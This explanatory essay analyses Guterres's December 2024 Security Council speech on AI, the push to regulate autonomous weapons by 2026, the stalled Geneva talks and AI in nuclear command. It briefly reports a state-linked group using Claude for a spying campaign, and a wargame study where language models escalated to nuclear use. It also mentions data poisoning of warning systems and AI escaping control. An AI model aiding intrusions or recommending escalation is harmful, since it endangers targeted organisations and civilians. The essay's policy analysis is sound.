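# António Guterres's remarks to the UN Security Council on artificial intelligence, 19 December 2024

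## The meeting and what Guterres said

On 19 December 2024 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), briefed the Security Council on artificial intelligence (AI). He said that AI was eroding human control over the use of force, the principle that people make decisions to attack and answer for them. He wanted governments to keep AI out of nuclear weapons. He called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and he named 2026 as the date for new rules. He also pressed states to set up two UN bodies on AI that they had agreed to in principle three months earlier.

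The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and can veto resolutions: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all UN members have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council exercises its power through resolutions, and UN members must carry out its decisions. At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council and its members read out statements, but the Council does not vote on a resolution.

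The Secretary-General has no vote on the Security Council. He runs the UN's staff, and the UN Charter lets him bring threats to the Council's attention, but his remarks are not binding. He can, however, put a demand and a deadline on the record, so that governments can be asked to explain if they miss it.

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members. The president draws up the month's programme, chairs the meetings and usually picks a few subjects of its own, known as signature events. The United States held the presidency in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken came to New York to chair two meetings. The U.S. Department of State's *Secretary Blinken's Travel to New York City* (2024) lists their subjects as AI and the humanitarian crisis in Sudan. The Associated Press' *Blinken is avoiding Ukraine and the Middle East* (2024) described the Council as more divided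 than ever and noted that neither meeting addressed the two conflicts on which the United States disagreed most with other permanent members.

Before the AI meeting, the United States circulated a concept note, a short paper on what it wanted members to discuss. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists the note's questions in its preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American diplomats asked how countries could ensure the responsible development of AI and govern it in a way that served peace and narrowed the digital divide between rich and poor countries. They also asked how to deal with its risks without a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation and shut out developing countries. Only the last question concerned military uses, for which it used the phrase "appropriate safeguards", and none of the questions mentioned a ban or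 a treaty.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that he had found the note "quite entertaining" (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024, S/PV.9821). He alleged that it was aimed at a world system of AI governance that would exempt certain industries and states. The note's questions contain no such exemption, and his evidence concerned the note's sponsor more than the note itself: American conduct on trade and climate, and the blacklisting of four Russian technology companies eight days earlier.

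Two scientists briefed the Council alongside Guterres. Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University and a member of Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board, spoke by video link. She asked governments to fund AI research and proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool countries' resources.

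### The speech in order

Guterres began by repeating a line from his first Council briefing on AI, in July 2023: technology will never again move as slowly as it does today. He said record investment had since produced models that could combine language, images, sound and video, and automate decisions. Tasks that once required years of human expertise could now be done in a heartbeat, he said, without giving an example. He said governments could not keep up, and he thought this gap was most dangerous in matters of war and peace.

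Guterres spoke briefly about AI's benefits. He said that in countries suffering from conflict, AI tools were already identifying food insecurity, predicting where extreme weather would displace people, and helping to find and clear landmines. He added that AI could soon spot patterns of unrest before violence broke out.

Guterres then said that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds" for military AI, though he named no war, army or system. Algorithms had "reportedly" already played a part in life-and-death decisions, from intelligence assessments to the selection of targets. Guyana's ambassador was more specific, mentioning reports of drones that monitored and sometimes attacked civilians in the Middle East. Later reporting supports Guterres. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that reported uses of AI in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine in 2025 turned policymakers'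 attention to decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data or proposes targets while a person formally decides. Both Guterres and SIPRI describe these uses as reported, which is reasonable because armies seldom publish how they choose targets.

In the same part of the speech, Guterres also covered border surveillance, predictive policing, cyberattacks, an arms race that invites miscalculation, and what he called quantum AI. He said that joining AI to nuclear weapons must be avoided "at all costs". He ended this part by insisting that people must never leave the fate of humankind to "the black box of an algorithm", meaning a system whose inner workings people cannot inspect. The UN's news service based its headline on that line, as in UN Geneva's *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

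After weapons, Guterres discussed false content and the resources that AI consumes, then turned to diplomacy. The General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI that year, one from the United States and one from China, and would soon consider another on military uses. An advisory body he had appointed had written a blueprint for governing AI. In September 2024 UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital technology and AI annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Guterres called the compact the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance. It committed members to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country would have a seat. It also included a request for ideas on how to finance AI in poorer countries, and Guterres warned that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would never be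 stable.

He then switched to French before making any of his specific requests. He urged states to set up the panel and launch the dialogue quickly. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that states must establish "new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons systems by 2026". He said that no country should design, develop, deploy or use military AI that violates international law, and that letting AI select or engage targets autonomously would be a violation. He also said that the Council's members should lead by example.

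### How the versions of the text differ

Because of that switch, the best-known demand in the speech, the ban, exists in English only as a translation. The official record in English reproduces speeches made in English and translates the rest, and the UN accepts corrections only to the original languages. The French text is therefore the one to use in any dispute about the wording of the ban. The UN library's catalogue entry, the UN Security Council's *Security Council, 79th year* (2024), lists the record in six languages, including French.

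In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in July 2023, Guterres (2023) backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "utilisées sans contrôle humain" (used without human control). The English record of December 2024 omits that qualifier and has only a call "for banning lethal autonomous weapons". He said he was reiterating an earlier call, so he probably still meant the narrower ban. *UN addresses AI and the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, traces the demand to his 2023 policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*, which asked for a treaty against systems that function without human control or oversight. The 2026 date belongs to the sentence about prohibitions and restrictions, which is looser than a ban.

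The United Nations also publishes an automatic transcript of the meeting's English audio. It includes the French passage in English, presumably in the interpreter's words, and gives both the ban and the date nearly word for word as in the record. This offers some support for the record's translation, though not fully independent support if the interpreter had a prepared text. The other differences are small. The transcript has "humanity" where the record has "humankind", as do the excerpts in a Philippine newspaper, Guterres (2024). The record also gives the numbers of the General Assembly resolutions, which Guterres did not read out. The speech-recognition software changed LeCun to "Jan Laakmann" and "AI-enabled cyberattacks could" to "AI enables cyber attacks, could", which makes a possibility sound like a fact.

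The UN press summary SC/15946, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, is a less reliable source. It covers the danger to human control, the nuclear warning and the request for the two UN bodies, but it doesn't attribute the call for a ban or the 2026 date to Guterres. Its closest statement is that several speakers joined his "repeated calls for adequate regulation on autonomous weapons", a much milder demand than a ban. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that he had not asked for a ban that day. It also lists Guyana among the countries worried about AI in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, but in the record the ambassador said "the Middle East". A notice at the bottom warns that the summary is not an official record. The UN's own news story did include the ban, and Global Issues reprinted it as *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN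 chief tells Security Council* (2024).

### Events and conjectures

Guterres mostly used the present tense for what he thought was already happening and "could" for everything else.

Guterres's warning about cyberattacks was also conjecture. He said AI-enabled attacks "could" cripple a country's critical infrastructure and paralyse essential services, but he cited no case. Other speakers made more modest claims about what was already happening. Blinken said that states and other groups were increasingly using AI to make their cyber operations more effective, and France's delegate said that it helped attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Firmer evidence came in November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had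 got into a few of them. Spying is far less severe than paralysing a country's services, but the campaign shows AI carrying out attacks that people used to carry out by hand.

The warning about quantum AI is the weakest part of the speech. Guterres said that such systems could breach the strongest defences and rewrite the rules of digital security "overnight". A quantum computer could find the factors of very large numbers far faster than an ordinary computer, which would break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic. But this attack needs a large and reliable quantum computer, which nobody was known to have in 2024, and it does not need AI. Guterres did not explain what AI would add. The word "overnight" also leaves out the work already done on defences. The American standards agency NIST had published replacement encryption methods four months before he spoke.

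Guterres said AI-made material was already manipulating public opinion and making truth "indistinguishable from outright lies", but he offered no evidence of how many people it had persuaded, which is hard to measure. He also speculated that deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people, "could" set off diplomatic crises and incite unrest.

Guterres also described competition for resources as a current problem. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, many use water for cooling, and their chips depend on minerals that few countries mine or refine. He said that this consumption, together with the rush for minerals, was creating "dangerous competition for resources and geopolitical tensions". The danger is his inference, and he gave no figures and named no dispute to support it. Makers of batteries and power grids want many of the same minerals, so it is unclear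 how much of the rivalry is due to AI. Of the speakers quoted here, only France raised a related point, promising to look at AI's environmental impact at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

### LeCun's case for calm

LeCun spoke directly after Guterres and was far more optimistic. He contradicted several of Guterres's warnings, though he did not address them one by one. He said predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation had "clearly been overblown". He also said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. Current AI, he said, did not understand the real world, had no persistent memory and could not "really reason or plan". The press summary presents the comparison with search engines as a remark about disinformation, but in the record it applies to current AI in general, which is a much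 bolder claim.

He closed by asking governments to unify their rules so that they would not hinder the development of open-source models. He had an interest in this because his employer, Meta, publishes the LLaMA family of open-source models, which by his count had been downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023.

Guterres is still partly right about disinformation. Blinken and the French delegate both said that people were already using AI in campaigns to distort public opinion, which could be true even if, as LeCun said, the predicted flood of disinformation had not arrived. None of them gave numbers. Li was the most careful of the four, listing disinformation among the known risks and saying that much remained to be understood about their scale and impact. Since then, image and video generators have made convincing fakes much easier to produce, so Guterres was right about what the tools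 would be able to do, but it is still hard to establish how far the fakes change people's minds.

LeCun's remarks on reasoning and planning were soon out of date. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades, and were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Proving theorems does not answer his separate point about the physical world. His comparison with textbooks also holds up less well now, because AI systems can carry out a break-in, which a textbook cannot do.

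LeCun expected machines to surpass human abilities, probably within a decade or two. He assured the Council that they would "do our bidding" because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape a person's. He gave no reason to think the guardrails would hold, and in late 2026 the methods for making AI systems follow instructions are still imperfect. Later in the meeting, South Korea's delegate named both AI that escapes human control and people who abuse AI as possible threats to peace.

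## Human control over the use of force and the call for a ban by 2026

Guterres supports a ban by arguing, at different points in the speech, that algorithms already help to decide whom armies attack, that people cannot see how those algorithms reach their results, and that law and ethics require a person to make such decisions and answer for them. He concludes that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Each step has some merit, but the best evidence that algorithms already help to choose targets comes from decision-support systems, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

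### The reports on AI targeting

Guterres did not explain his "reportedly", but Slovenia's delegate cited Gaza, where, according to reports, AI was helping to identify targets in densely populated residential areas, with heavy loss of civilian life.

The magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the best known of those reports in April 2024. In it, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, a pace at which one person could get through the whole list in about five working weeks.

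The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal requirements.

The two sides agree that software helped analysts and that a person formally approved the targets, but they dispute how much that approval meant. No outside body has examined the system, and the error rate and the 20 seconds come only from the officers. The officers also said that commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. People set that policy, and it would have killed many civilians even if the target list had been perfect. Slovenia's link between AI and the casualties is plausible, but the reports can't show how many of the deaths were due to the software.

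InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war in Iran. The number suggests speed but doesn't show how carefully officers checked the results.

There is less evidence of weapons that attack on their own. Guyana's ambassador told the Council that AI weapons already had authority to select targets without further human approval, but she named none. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters, and that it could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the head of its manufacturer said an operator must press a button first. Activists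 say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Opacity and responsibility

Guterres's term "black box" fits only some weapons software. Many older weapons follow rules that programmers wrote and can read. Modern image recognition, however, relies on neural networks, which acquire their settings through training, and engineers often cannot explain why a network labelled one picture a tank and another a bus.

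Opacity alone is also a poor reason for a ban, and unpredictability is a stronger one. Commanders fire missiles whose electronics they could not explain, because they know from tests how often the missiles miss. They need to be able to predict what a weapon will do in the place where they send it. Neural networks make that hard, since good results on a test range may not carry over to smoke, snow or disguised enemy vehicles. In a joint appeal in October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

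The legal step depends on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. People who plan an attack must distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. These duties fall on people, and a court cannot punish a machine. But the main treaties do not mention "human control" or specify how close to the moment of firing a person must decide. The standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sets no minimum.

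Guterres also called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed" in an August 2024 report (Klare and Liang, 2024). *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* quotes that report and also describes a summit in Seoul that September, where some speakers argued instead that military AI could reduce humanitarian harm. If a machine made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, civilians would be better off with the machine. That possibility is a difficulty for anyone who wants to ban every such weapon regardless of its record.

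It does not answer the point about responsibility, though. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every copy, and after a wrongful killing a court needs to identify someone who foresaw the result or should have. This supports requiring commanders to limit the target, area and duration of an attack, and to be able to foresee what the weapon will do within those limits. It supports an outright ban only on weapons for which no commander could meet these requirements.

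### Three demands, three weapons

Within four sentences, Guterres made demands that cover quite different weapons. The ban, in its 2023 form, applied only to weapons used without human control. The "prohibitions and restrictions" would leave many autonomous weapons legal under certain conditions. His sentence on unlawful uses of AI covered any reliance on it "to select or engage targets autonomously".

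A missile-defence system such as Phalanx, the gun that protects American warships, can automatically detect and fire at an incoming missile, because a crew would be too slow. The crew supervises and can switch it off, so the 2023 version of the ban would not cover it, but the unqualified wording of December 2024 might. Read literally, Guterres's sentence on selecting or engaging targets would prohibit it, and hardly any navy would accept that. Restrictions would suit it well, as it already has a narrow kind of target and a small area to defend. Even missile defence carries risks. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed both crew members.

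A loitering munition is harder to classify. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source without further human approval. Whether the ban covers it depends on whether launching it at a chosen time over a chosen area counts as human control, and states disagree about that. Restrictions could settle the matter by permitting attacks on radars in a defined area and forbidding attacks on people. A munition that used a camera to find people would then be illegal, even if its electronics were much the same. Guterres's sentence on selecting targets would rule out both weapons.

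A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover an officer who takes seconds to approve names from a computer's list, because a person formally decides and an ordinary aircraft drops the bomb. Restrictions on autonomous weapons would not cover this practice either, unless negotiators added a rule on how people must review targets that software has proposed. Only the phrase "select or engage" comes close to covering it, and only if a 20-second approval does not count as a decision. Guterres's two main demands are therefore least able to stop the practice behind his strongest evidence.

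Guterres's sentence on selecting and engaging targets makes more sense as a description of what he wanted the law to be than as a statement of existing law. No treaty contains such a general rule, and if one did, there would be less need for new prohibitions by 2026.

### The objections

Britain has argued that existing international law is enough. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that in 2026 the United States also largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Switzerland's delegate told the Council in 2024 that existing law applied fully to AI, but he did not conclude that new rules were unnecessary. General law also applied to blinding lasers, but states still banned them specifically in 1995. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, but it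 doesn't settle the disputed questions of how long a munition may search for a target and how thoroughly an officer must check a name on a list.

Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, also objected that the states discussing these weapons in Geneva had not agreed even on terminology, and that it was "premature" to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. The complaint about terminology had some basis. Klare and Liang describe a session in August 2024 at which delegates spent much of their time on how to define the weapons and how much human oversight the law required. But negotiators usually settle definitions while they draft a treaty, and a draft that circulated in Geneva in late 2024 already gave a working description of the weapons as ones that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening. The harder disagreement is over what counts as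 human control, and a few more years of seminars are unlikely to resolve it.

A ban would hardly be "premature", since diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Early rules can cover the wrong things. The talks concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves, while armies were adopting software that draws up target lists. But that is a reason to write broader rules rather than to wait, because governments will find it harder to give up weapons they have already bought in large numbers.

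Blinken offered the Council voluntary guidelines as an alternative. Nearly 60 governments had joined an American initiative under which senior officials would oversee the development and deployment of military AI, including in weapons, and forces would use it in line with humanitarian law. Guidelines are quick to write and can attract military powers that would refuse a treaty. But a senior official who approves a weapons programme does not examine each strike, and a later government can drop a voluntary promise. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and by late September it had not published the new version, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The American revision is a fair illustration of why Ecuador, Mozambique and Algeria had asked for binding rules at the Council meeting.

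### Where the 2026 date came from

Guterres first set the 2026 deadline in *A New Agenda for Peace*, in July 2023. He asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by then, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. It would contain the narrower ban and rules for all other autonomous weapons. He and Spoljaric repeated the date in their joint appeal in October 2023, and he included it in his August 2024 report. They renewed the appeal in August 2026. ABC News describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, but he had asked states to finish them by then.

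The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons and takes its decisions by consensus. States discuss rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems in its Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties told the group to work until 2026 and to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". This task was less demanding than the one Guterres set. Meeting his deadline depended on the parties agreeing to turn the elements into a treaty, which they had not done.

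The General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by wide margins. It adopted the first, 78/241, in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. A year later, 17 days before Guterres spoke, it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions; Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Resolution 79/239 on military AI, which he mentioned in his speech, passed five days after the speech by 159 to 2 with 5 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another text on autonomous weapons by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

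These resolutions are not binding, and states that voted for more discussion did not necessarily support a ban. Klare and Liang note that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 47 supporters of some prohibition or regulation among the 58 submissions from states or groups of states for the August 2024 report. The coalition listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries opposed to or undecided on a treaty.

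### How consensus shaped the result

In September 2026, the expert group held its last session before the deadline. On the final day, American and Russian diplomats pressed for deletions for about 15 hours in a meeting closed to cameras and civil society observers. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, almost twice the number of diplomats in most other delegations, and smaller teams could not keep up. This account comes from The Washington Post, which cited documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks. The deletions included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) singles out the requirement for human review, which was the provision most relevant to the reports from Gaza.

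The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Review Conference, which they hold every five years. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Italy, France and Germany, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Under the Irish-led plan, experts would have spent 25 days in 2027 drafting a protocol. A smaller group of Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium wanted a binding treaty within a year.

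Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules too. France now wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both had signed the October call but retreated from it within a month.

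By the middle of the week, supporters of a treaty were clearly in the majority. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, about three quarters of the convention's parties if all 98 belong to it. Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states wanted new law, while the ICRC had earlier counted more than 70 that were ready to start negotiations.

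*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text shrank, though Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. On Thursday evening, the proposal to negotiate a protocol had square brackets around its main parts, the usual sign that delegates disagree. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

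Guterres had used the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" in December 2024. The remaining agreement was to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with the experts due to report in 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He still expected the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation.

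A consensus rule favours states that are content without an agreement. Russia could wait, while the states that wanted a treaty feared ending up with no agreement and kept making concessions, as a Brazilian diplomat admitted to Politico. The same rule will apply in 2028. Nebenzia had told the Council in 2024 that the Geneva expert group was a proper place for this subject, but when the group's parent conference was ready to negotiate, Russia blocked it.

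Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it two more years of delay. Her view fits the text better, because nothing in it commits a state to binding rules. The convention's record is discouraging too. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats The Guardian's statement that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is right except for a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

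Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty, and five European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A majority could write strong rules on autonomous weapons in the same way, but the countries building the most advanced ones would probably stay out.

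## AI and nuclear weapons

Guterres devoted two sentences of his December 2024 speech to nuclear weapons. He called the integration of AI with them "particularly alarming, with potentially disastrous consequences", and added, "We must avoid it at all costs." He was speaking English at that point, so these are his own words, not an interpreter's. Read literally, the second sentence would keep AI out of every part of nuclear forces, from the satellites that look for missiles to the radios that carry launch orders.

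In a June 2024 video message to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, Guterres said outright that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council's record of his December remarks does not contain that statement, but the rule follows from his general demand there for humans to keep control over "decision-making functions".

At the December meeting, Blinken and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described a narrower rule than the one Guterres wanted. Blinken said that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed in November that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu reported the same conversation, which took place in Lima. In the English translation of his speech, the leaders agreed that the weapons themselves must be under human control, which sounds broader. But the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of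 the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes the affirmation of 16 November 2024 as a promise to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Guterres wanted AI kept away from everything around that decision as well.

### From the sensor to the launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Warning officers check whether the signals are real and raise the alarm. Analysts estimate how many missiles are coming, who fired them and where they will land. Advisers give the leader a short list of responses, the leader decides, and crews send a coded order to submarines, bombers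 and missile silos.

AI could do some of the work at every step, and the two rules treat most of it differently.

| Step | What AI could do | Does Guterres's 2024 wording permit it? | Does the Biden–Xi rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out rocket plumes in satellite images | No | Yes |
| Warning | Combine satellite and radar data and raise an alarm | No | Yes |
| Analysis | Estimate the size, origin and targets of an attack | No | Yes |
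| Advice | Rank the possible responses | No | Yes |
| Decision | Choose to launch | No | No |
| Transmission | Encode and route the order | No | Yes, if a person gave the order |

Transmission needs the extra condition because a machine that could send a valid launch order by itself would in effect decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system could send launch orders to surviving missiles after a strike had killed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve.

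Britain and France have their own formula, which the Assembly's resolution also quotes. They promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers warning, analysis and advice, and "executing" covers transmission. The formula allows AI at all these steps as long as people stay in charge of them. It covers more than the Biden–Xi rule, and governments could keep it far more easily than Guterres's formula. Its weak point is the word "involvement", which also describes an officer who clicks "confirm" while paying little attention.

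### A leader with six minutes

Suppose an AI warning system reports missiles rising from a submarine off the coast. They could land in about 15 minutes. Officers spend part of that time checking the report and reaching the president, who is left with perhaps six minutes, the figure Ronald Reagan gave in his memoirs. The screen shows an attack, a confidence level of 97 per cent, and three responses ranked by another program. The president consults the general on duty, who has seen the same screen, and then orders a launch.

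The president made that decision, so it meets the Biden–Xi rule. But software supplied the facts, how confident to be in them and the options. The president had no time to look for other information or options, so human control over the decision gave no protection if the software was wrong.

Much simpler machines have already given a false warning of nuclear attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger and partly because he did not trust the new system. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket plumes. Petrov assessed warnings and had no say over a launch, so a government could replace him with software and still keep the promise Biden and Xi made to maintain human control over the decision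 to use nuclear weapons.

### Total avoidance or limited use

The 1983 alarm is a good argument for Guterres's rule. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system on missile tests and simulations, and simulations tend to leave out things like an unusual angle of sunlight. An enemy could also feed the system false data. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts, including former military officials, have warned that such "poisoning" could lead to hasty or misguided launch decisions. According to the Assembly's resolution, AI could also shorten the time for a response.

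People may also trust AI too much. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an algorithm. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to trained warning officers, but it suggests that a short course on AI could increase overreliance.

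*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides newer evidence on the advice step. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure; at most, they lowered the level of violence.

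Twenty-one games is a small sample, no humans played them for comparison, and the developers have since replaced all three models. An earlier study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them a good deal. Neither study shows what a military system would recommend in a real crisis, but both show that a language model's ranked list of responses can lean towards escalation, and the Biden–Xi rule lets a president rely on such a list.

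One argument for limited use is that people and older computers also make terrible mistakes. In November 1979 American warning screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Software that compared the display with raw radar and satellite readings might have caught the error in seconds. Faster analysis could also give a leader more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the American nuclear forces, argued in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Britain's delegate told the Council that AI offered better decision-making and early warning, but he was speaking about peace and security in general.

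In a hypothetical example, a real surprise attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and the present warning system produces a serious false alarm once every ten years. Over a thousand years, that would mean about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so about 99 per cent of alarms would be false. If AI cut false alarms to one every hundred years, there would still be ten for each real attack, and about 91 per cent of alarms would be false.

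A warning system that produces one-tenth as many false alarms greatly reduces the danger of a mistaken launch if leaders stay as sceptical as before. But officers who have never seen a false alarm may well believe the first one. If they and their leaders become more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the danger increases overall.

So accuracy alone can't settle the argument, and a lot depends on how armed forces train people to use the system. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organisations than on the abilities of any one model.

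Guterres's rule would prevent these dangers, but it would also rule out software that might catch the next training exercise mistaken for an attack. It would also be very hard to check, since no nuclear power will let outsiders inspect its warning computers. Those computers have automated part of the work since the Cold War, so it is hard to say where AI begins. The Biden–Xi rule is too narrow, as it covers only one of the six steps. A more useful rule would require people to confirm any alarm from AI with a separate kind of sensor that does not depend on the same software before acting on it. The United States already looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar. A similar rule for advice could require human planners to draw up the options before anyone sees a machine's ranking.

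### What Guterres said later

In September 2025 Guterres returned to the Council and took up the narrower rule. He said decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines", according to Mishra's UN news report, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. This is close to what Biden and Xi had affirmed, and a government could agree with it while using AI for warning and advice.

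On 24 November 2026, Guterres called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communications a recipe for catastrophe, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that, until nuclear weapons are gone, only humans may decide whether to use them. The Portuguese newspaper Observador also used the phrase "recipe for catastrophe" in its headline, *Guterres alerta que IA no comando nuclear seria "receita para catástrofe"* (2026).

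The 2026 version is the clearest of the three. Guterres referred to the command system, where the danger lies, instead of nuclear weapons in general, and he stated the rule about the decision that was missing in 2024. The 2026 version is also softer in one respect, because he warned governments about the consequences of integration rather than telling them to avoid it at all costs, as he had in 2024.

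### Pledges and votes

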